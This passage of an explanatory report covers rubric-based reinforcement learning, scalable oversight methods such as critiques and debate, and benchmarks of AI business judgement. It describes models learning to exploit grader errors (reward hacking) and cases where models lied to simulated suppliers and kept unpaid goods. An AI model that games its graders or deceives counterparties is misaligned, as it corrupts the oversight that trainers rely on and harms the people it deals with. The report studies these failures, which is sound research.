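| Treats the $1.4 million already spent as a reason to carry on | −4 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives this formula for the reward:

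R = [Σ⁺ wₖgₖ + Σ⁻ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Σ⁺ sums over the criteria with positive weights and Σ⁻ over those with negative weights. An answer earns points for each good feature it has and each fault it avoids, and its reward is always between 0 and 1.

The weights in the example add up to 14, ignoring the minus sign. An answer that discusses the warehouses and the link, omits the backlog of faults and avoids the mistake about money scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or about 0.79. The persuasive memo that a hurried rater might prefer scores 0, because it has none of the good features and argues that cancelling would waste the $1.4 million. The cautious memo scores 1, so for this pair the rubric corrects the rater's mistake.

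But a model could also write: "I have considered whether the warehouses can run both systems, compared the rate of new faults with the rate of repairs, and noted that nobody has estimated the work on the link. On balance, I recommend cutting the scope." This answer merely mentions the three good features and avoids the fault, so it can score 1 too, even though it recommends a version the warehouses can't use. The specialist could prevent this by requiring the answer to conclude that the warehouses can't run both systems, but only if she knew that fact and foresaw the evasion.

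### HealthBench and its physicians

The best-known collection of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for these conversations, or roughly ten for each, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For example, one criterion gives points for advising the reader to see a health professional, and another deducts points for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

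HealthBench uses a slightly different formula. It adds the points for every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total positive points. In the warehouse example, an empty answer scores 0 under this formula, whereas the other formula gives it 4/14 for avoiding the fault. An answer with all three good features and the fault scores 6/10.

Physicians also checked the automatic grader, GPT-4.1, by marking answers themselves against 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these marks, which cover 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and marking at random at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35% of cases.

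GPT-4.1 achieved a macro-F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians. This measure weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a grader that marks everything as met scores about 0.43. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as agreement among physicians. In a smaller comparison of 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), model graders scored slightly lower against physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than physicians scored against one another (0.728).

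A grader that matches a physician about as well as a second physician does is a real achievement, but it also shows that yes-or-no criteria don't remove disagreement among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how harshly physicians marked explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and that the wording of the criteria explained little of their disagreement. More than 80% of the variation was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant information, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. These gaps and ambiguities explained only about 3% of the variation, but they are still a reason to give graders the project files.

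### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, were among the first to use such rubrics as rewards. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models, rather than experts, wrote the rubric for each question from a reference answer.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for the safer dose and 4 for explaining why the doses differ.

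Models trained with the best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained on a grader's marks out of ten. A smaller experiment, which trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, suggests where the gain comes from.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks out of ten | 23.9% |
| Marks out of ten, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
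| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a good answer provided most of the improvement over plain marks, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The physicians' own rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, which is encouraging for a company with few specialists. But someone still has to supply the reference answers, and nobody has one for the late warehouse project.

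For these figures, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten instead of using the formula, and this worked better overall than adding up weights. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the main tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that grader.

Later methods check criteria with code wherever they can. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. They used ordinary code to check criteria such as a date or a position in the picture, and a language model to judge the rest. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however many other points it scores. Across 15 tests, the average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training with verifiable rewards alone, depending on the training data. In the warehouse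 rubric, an answer that ignores how the warehouses would switch systems can still score 9/14, but it would score 0 under this method if the specialist marked that criterion as essential.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a model to build small web applications. After this reinforcement learning, the model's pass rate on their main test was 41.25%, up 14.4 points. Their criteria describe behaviour, such as whether a panel opens when the user clicks a button. The grader infers this from the code, but anyone who doubts its verdict can click the button to check. A plan for a warehouse project can't be tested this way.

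### When the model learns to fool the grader

Three of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards* later helped to write a much less favourable study of the method. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, examines whether answers improve as rubric scores rise. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics, and compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models that played no part in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results.

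The researchers separately measured two possible causes of misleading scores. To find grading errors, they gave the panel the same answers and rubrics that the training grader had used, so any difference in the scores had to come from the grading. To find gaps in the rubrics, they asked the panel's models to compare answers with and without a rubric. If the same models prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric is probably missing something.

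On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both. A 17% error rate on medical criteria might be tolerable in a one-off test, but training repeatedly rewards the answers that benefit from those errors.

The researchers therefore measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader's errors in much the same way.

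HealthBench, which the researchers used as an independent check, showed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong grader, it rose to 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups, which would be easy to reproduce in advice to a manager.

| What the grader accepted | Share of cases | Example from a project memo |
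|---|---|---|
| Only part of what the criterion required | 36.0% | The memo says how fast testers find faults, but not how fast developers fix them |
| Something the answer never stated | 34.6% | The memo says the link "needs attention", and the grader infers that nobody has estimated the work |
| A related but different point | 29.4% | The memo discusses training warehouse staff, and the grader counts this as discussing whether both systems can run at once |

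The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same. A better grader seems to have the same weaknesses but show them less often. In *Autorubric*, two model graders marking research reports disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. This is a concern for managerial advice, because a recommendation on whether to cancel a project depends heavily on critical analysis.

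A company can get some warning that its model has stopped learning anything useful. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. But this check measures only whether the model is still learning the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric describes good advice.

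### When the rubric leaves something out

Stronger graders didn't fix the gaps in rubrics. After a model had medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Before training | After training |
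|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had become almost three times as long. The researchers think this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for errors and other things it should avoid. The model could earn points by adding more facts, warnings and headings, and lost little when some of the facts were wrong. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by training on rubrics with a different balance.

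It is hard to remedy this by adding more faults to the rubric, because a specialist can list ten things a good project plan should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might contain. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the faults from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's score didn't change. They suggest that writing a useful list of faults requires anticipating how the model will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

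The panel's verdict without the rubric isn't a neutral standard either. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the untrained model. The researchers also didn't ask doctors which answers they preferred. Still, all three judges separately found the same decline, and a manager will notice having to read a memo three times as long.

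Expert-written rubrics appear to have smaller gaps. Faults carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, and 30% of a set of 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describe content to avoid. When the researchers repeated their comparison on HealthBench, the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41. However, the model hadn't trained on the physicians' rubrics, and it might have found more ways to exploit them if it had.

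Using the strong grader instead of the weak one cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A company that trains on rubrics should therefore pay for a strong grader. It should also have people compare the model's answers from before and after training without looking at the rubric, since the rubric score doesn't measure anything the rubric omits.

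### Criteria written after seeing the answers

Experts usually write a fixed rubric before the model has produced the answers to be scored, so they have to guess which differences will matter. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a model can guess badly. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, worse than chance, with rubrics it had written from the question alone. When it saw sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

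Their own method raised accuracy to 73.3%. If more than two of eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. For example, all eight memos might "give a timetable", but only two might give evidence that it is realistic. The method also removes criteria that overlap or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This last filter assumes that the strong model's answers are better, so it could discard the criterion about running both systems if the strong model wrote the more polished memo but missed the problem.

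An adaptive rubric takes this further by changing with every pair of answers. In the *Open Rubric System* of Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), a model lists the important differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria about them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A positive score means that the first answer is better on that point. With vₖ as the score for criterion k, the overall preference is

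s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the grader compares the cautious memo with the persuasive one, instead of rating each on an absolute scale. It gives the cautious memo 2 for dealing with the switch between systems (weight 5), 1 for accuracy (weight 3) and −2 for lacking a timetable (weight 2). The weighted average is (10 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 0.9 in favour of the cautious memo.

Jia and colleagues compared this method with two others by training the same model with each. The model averaged 71.3 on five public tests with this method, 69.4 when the grader scored each answer separately against a rubric, and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. One test accounts for more than two-thirds of the gain over the ordinary reward model, so this is modest evidence of a general improvement.

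Comparing answers can also miss flaws that they share, which matters for specialised advice. If both memos overlook how the warehouses will switch systems, the grader may never write a criterion about it. A fixed rubric written by a warehouse specialist would penalise both. For a narrow domain, it is probably better to combine a few fixed criteria that experts consider essential with adaptive ones for everything else. Jia and colleagues do something similar by giving the grader general guidelines, which experts can edit for each field.

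### What a rubric makes checkable

A rubric helps most with delay, because a grader can score a plan on the day the model writes it. But the weights are still predictions. The specialist gives 5 points for discussing the warehouses because she expects projects that overlook them to fail, and if she is wrong, training will teach the model her mistake. A rubric can also contain a shared bias, such as favouring dated milestones, but a written bias is much easier to question and delete than one hidden in thousands of comparisons.

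The rubric can require the model to compare cancelling, adding staff and cutting the scope, but it provides no evidence about which would have turned out best.

Disagreement about priorities also remains, although a rubric makes it easier to see. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, with 5 points for saving cash and 3 for keeping promises to customers. Advice to cancel the project scores 5/8 and advice to add staff scores 3/8. If the head of sales persuades the company to swap the weights, the scores swap too. No grader can determine which weights are right, but the managers can debate them before training starts instead of leaving the choice to whichever raters the company hires.

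Experts also know things they can't put into criteria. The nurses who spotted infections early couldn't at first say what they had noticed. In the study of nine experts and their business proposals, adding the experts' stated criteria usually made a model's predictions worse. A veteran manager might write the criterion "notices when a team has stopped complaining" but may not be able to explain how she tells a contented team from one that has given up. For such judgements, a company still needs her verdicts on whole answers.

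Even the knowledge that experts can write down takes time to collect. Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 prompts in their smaller experiment. At half an hour per rubric, four specialists working full-time would need about 11 weeks to write that many. It may be quicker to put a good checklist in the model's instructions. In the May 2026 study, the untrained model scored 0.25 on the medical rubrics without seeing them and 0.75 when they were in its instructions. Training with the weak grader never raised the model's score above 0.38 without seeing the rubrics. Part of that advantage is artificial, because many of the criteria state facts that the answer should contain. A general checklist for late projects could remind the model to ask how the warehouses will switch systems, but it couldn't supply the answer.

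## Can AI assistance help people judge what they could not judge alone?

A specialist who writes a rubric has to decide in advance what a good plan contains. Developers can also help the rater while he judges. Suppose he has ten minutes to choose between two memos about the late warehouse software. In that time, another model could read the project files and point out what the memos omit. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they want human supervision to keep up as models take on harder work. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long report on public policy, which people can't give useful feedback on if they don't understand the science or the implications.

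Leike frames the problem as classification: a rater has to sort answers into two groups, such as true and false statements. A correct sorting exists, but usually nobody can look it up. A model's help is useful if it brings the rater's sorting closer to the correct one, but it is hard to tell whether it does.

This framing fits questions of fact, such as whether the head of operations can run the old and new software side by side in her warehouses. It fits her company's disagreements about priorities less well, because they may have no correct answer for an assistant to help a rater reach.

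### Splitting the decision into parts

Most raters can't tell whether the company should cut the scope, but they could judge answers to smaller questions. The warehouse manager knows whether both systems can run at once. A program can count the faults that testers find and developers fix each week. The lead developer can estimate the work on the link to the old system. A model could collect these answers and show the rater how the recommendation depends on them.

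Christiano doubted that people could evaluate consequences unaided, and proposed a method called amplification. A person works on a hard question with several copies of a model, each of which answers a smaller question. Developers then train the model to give, in one step, the answer that the person and the copies reached together. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions.

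*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which gives raters similar help. Developers might first train a model to summarise the fault log, since people can rate those summaries. Raters would then use the summaries to rate a second model's forecasts of the release date, and use those forecasts to rate a third model's advice on whether to cancel.

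Both proposals depend on judging being easier than doing. Leike and colleagues assume that this is true of many tasks, but note that when a question has very few possible answers, such as yes or no, checking an answer may be no easier than finding it. The head of operations' question is close to this exception, because she has only three options. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But Wen and colleagues found that training could make explanations of wrong answers more convincing. An explanation is therefore most useful when it rests on claims that somebody can check separately, for example by phoning the warehouse manager.

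Errors in the parts can also add up. If a recommendation depends on five answers and the rater has an independent 90% chance of judging each one correctly, he will judge all five correctly only 59% of the time. He may also miss the fatal flaw if neither his questions nor the model's cover how the warehouses would switch systems.

The 2018 paper proposes a research programme but doesn't test it on human raters. The closest evidence comes from rubrics such as HealthBench's, where physicians often disagreed even about small yes-or-no questions.

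### A model that points out flaws

A simpler form of help is a critique. OpenAI tried this on computer code, as Leike described in 2024. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and wrote down what they had done. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a critic model to point out flaws. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike estimated that this improvement would otherwise have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the first stage of training. However, the test used the same kind of inserted bugs as the training.

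The researchers also tested whether the critic helped people. Raters had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them or writing tests. Raters with the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would show a clearer effect.

Newer models have produced clearer gains, at least when the judge is also a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. In one version, a critic of the same strength also said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

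| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The score is macro-F1, the same measure used for HealthBench's grader. The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The drop in wrong approvals is the improvement that matters most for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

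The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once the critic had given an opinion, which it treated as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a company could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

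A good critique of the warehouse memo would name something the rater can check. He could look in the site survey to check a claim that the scanners can connect to only one system, but he could only decide whether to believe a claim that the team seems overconfident. Critics can also invent problems, as Elasky and colleagues note from earlier work on code and summaries. If a critic wrongly claimed that a customer's contract ruled out a partial release, a hurried rater might reject a sound plan.

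Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In another OpenAI experiment that Leike described, researchers trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and another to write wrong solutions that looked right. They trained both to convince a small model, which was learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the first model's solutions more accurately and in less time. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people's accuracy fell. But making its solutions easier to check meant that the first model solved far fewer problems than it could have.

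### Two models argue before a judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. One model might tell the head of operations to cut the scope and the other to cancel. The persuasive memo never mentions how the warehouses would switch systems, but an opposing model would have a good reason to bring it up.

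Early debate results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and others let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped judges answer questions about it. The same year, Kenton and others used weaker models as judges and found that, without such hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early gains may have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which would still help a manager. A head of operations who hasn't read 400 pages of project files is much like a judge who can't see the text. But neither debater can quote an explanation of how the warehouses work if the files don't contain one.

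*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment with people, which used no hidden text. It collected 507 judgements about little-known developments in science and technology. Participants first chose which of two statements was true. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true.

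| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The second and fourth improvements were statistically significant. The third result wasn't clearly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that people could apply what they had learned to a related question.

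The 16-point gain from reading a debate is less impressive because participants started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps to explain the low start. A debate that only confused everyone into guessing would therefore have raised accuracy. The debates did better than that, but people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time after reading them.

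Confident participants were right more often. Of all the participants who had read a debate and then judged alone or in human groups, 61.3% were right before any discussion, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A company could therefore train only on verdicts that raters feel sure about, although it would need more raters. Voting also seems a better use of raters' time than a meeting, since discussing the question after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62% to 63%.

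The same debates had mixed effects when the judge was a model, an option that companies short of raters may want. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs and made them reach a consensus, the discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

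### When people rely on the help too much

Assistance can make a person's judgement more accurate and still leave it less accurate than the model's own answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. They answered alone, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, while the model by itself was right 75% of the time.

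Let q be the share of questions the model gets right, s the share of its right answers that people overrule, and c the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Then

assisted accuracy = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)c

Each person saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right answer to it, so c was 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also overruled about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so s was about 18%. They therefore lost more right answers by disagreeing with the model than they gained. As models improve, it gets harder for people to improve on their answers. If the model were right 95% of the time and people still corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, they would have to overrule fewer than 2% of its right answers to be more accurate than the model alone.

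Some of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall, and their probability estimates were worse. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's long answers by searching the web. People became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. A rater who looks up the warehouse plan's claims may also become more confident in wrong ones if he searches mainly for support.

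A 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and others had been more encouraging. People who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on factual questions. They think people may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model, which would have produced good scores without any skill at catching the model's mistakes.

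Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models learn more. It may last longer in management, because even a more capable model won't have information about how a company's warehouses work unless someone provides it. The head of operations would probably add most by correcting facts she knows first-hand and least by second-guessing the arithmetic.

A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. However, when people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination usually did better than either. A company should therefore find out whether the person or the model is better at each part of a decision before pairing them.

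### Can human judges be a sound base for oversight?

Irving, who has worked on oversight at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), thinks that people can be part of a working system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about controlling superintelligence, is much more doubtful that any such system is within reach. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records the 90-minute debate they held in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions in general, but it implies that panels of human judges wouldn't be enough either.

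Irving had explained part of his reasoning to Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in June. He gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who could choose when to call a vote as majority leader of the US Senate. Johnson watched senators come and go, and called the vote when enough of his opponents were out of the room. Irving argued that an equally skilled rival could have exposed the trick, and the other senators could then have changed the rule. By the same reasoning, a judge in a debate wouldn't have to discover every trick herself, as long as someone equally capable pointed it out and she could recognise it.

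Irving is far from certain that this will work. He told Reed that all the companies' evidence comes from models that aren't yet superintelligent, and that he expects a sharp change when they are. According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which he co-wrote, debate needs "good human input", among other things, to reward the right behaviour. Debate also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are so long or tangled that nobody can easily find the flaw. Irving has written that experiments since the first debate paper were too weak to detect this problem. A project plan with 300 linked tasks could contain such a flaw, even if each task looks reasonable.

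Human input can also be predictably bad. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a varied jury might reduce this danger. Their own voting results fit this. A company that accepts either Yudkowsky's pessimism or Irving's list of requirements still has to find judges whose errors differ.

### Testing the help without knowing the right answer

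In all these experiments, researchers could check people's or models' verdicts against answers they already knew, such as whether a program passed its tests, what the law was, or which statement about a technology was true. Nobody had to predict whether a lead developer would resign, or decide how much a promise to a customer was worth. The results suggest that AI assistance can expose a false claim in a memo, but they provide hardly any evidence on whether it leads to better choices between cancelling a project and adding staff.

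A company can still learn something about its own raters. Leike suggests taking an answer of unknown quality and adding a flaw, which very likely makes it worse than the original. The head of operations could ask her lead tester to do this with 50 old project plans. He might swap the numbers of faults found and fixed in one plan, and remove the requirement to run both systems during the switch from another. Raters would then compare each altered plan with the original, some with a critic's help and some without. If the helped raters preferred the original much more often than the others did, the critic would be useful for flaws of that kind.

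Leike warns that it is difficult to make the inserted flaws natural. A swapped number may be much easier to spot than a weak assumption hidden by a model in a confident sentence. He therefore also wants to train models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This would make the test harder, but raters would still be comparing a plan with a damaged copy of it. The head of operations also needs raters who can choose between two competent plans, one for cancelling and one for adding staff, and damaging a plan cannot create a test of that skill.

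## Do today's models show managerial judgement, and did human feedback teach it?

A company can also test a model's judgement by letting the model make decisions and watching what happens. Researchers have done this with simulated companies and a few real shops. By late 2026 the best models could finish many well-defined professional projects, but they were much worse at running a business. It is less clear how much of their skill came from people's ratings.

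### Work with a clear brief

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests models on office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from nine major US industries, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped develop them, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models produce documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, which experts judged in the original test.

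Artificial Analysis runs its own version and gives each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically level. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't show whether any of the work would satisfy the head of operations.

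Anyone judging a finished document can also mistake good presentation for good analysis. AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects, scores the two separately. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analysis but lower on presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models.

Which model ranks higher also depends on the scoring method. In the results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scores 66.1% on AA-Briefcase's rubric and has an Elo rating of 1785. Another model in the same table has a lower rubric score, 61.2%, but a higher Elo rating, 1800.

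The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as any other model in Anthropic's table.

This is very fast progress, but a freelance project starts after the client has decided what she wants. The head of operations could perhaps have such a model write a well-specified piece of the warehouse software, but she would still have to decide whether the company should build it.

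### Running a simulated company

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests longer chains of decisions by having a model run a simulated vending machine. Some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or drifted into long, irrelevant "meltdowns" from which it rarely recovered.

Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run businesses, made *Vending-Bench 2* as a harder version of Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, or four times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That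 figure is a calculation, not the score of a person who took the test.

Some models lied to earn more in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then claimed to a second supplier that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. But a developer who trained a model on its final balance would reward Opus's lie, because it lowered the model's costs.

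*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave models a more complicated business. Each model ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with no customers and $1 million. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. It had to infer customer satisfaction from sales records, cancellations and social media posts. Costs often came weeks before the benefits, and competitors kept improving their products.

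In the best of three runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models finished with less than they had started with, or went bankrupt. A simple set of fixed rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because the researchers tried many versions and reported the best. But $15.8 million isn't a demanding target, since they loosely estimate that a company could make up to $2.2 billion.

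Judging the models by their best run also makes them look better than they are, because a real company has only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, and Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt once.

Cash on the last day is also an imperfect measure of good management. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer numbers fall to zero by day 420. This does not hurt the score in a simulation that ends on day 500, but the owners of a real software company would probably want it to still have customers at the end.

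One result supports the idea of scoring forecasts. Each week, the models predicted how much cash they would have four weeks later. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 made much smaller errors in the early weeks than three models that earned less. A comparison of five models is weak evidence, but a company could easily collect the same data on its own adviser.

None of the actions in the simulation involves managing staff. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the disagreement over the warehouse software. A model had to move money between a company's business units after hearing conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Nearly all the plans obeyed the company's constraints. The models did worst at judging how boldly to act. They sometimes followed a single adviser, became cautious when the situation was unclear,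 or ignored earlier decisions.

Dai and colleagues tested five fairly weak models, each once on each of 13 scenarios, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They also decided in advance which ranges of boldness were acceptable. They cite a consultancy's finding that companies that moved more of their capital between units created more value, but perhaps successful companies had more good places to move it.

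Bigger models aren't necessarily better at allocating money. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested 11 models on managing a simulated company's resources over time, and one with 9 billion parameters did significantly better than one with 397 billion.

### Running a real shop

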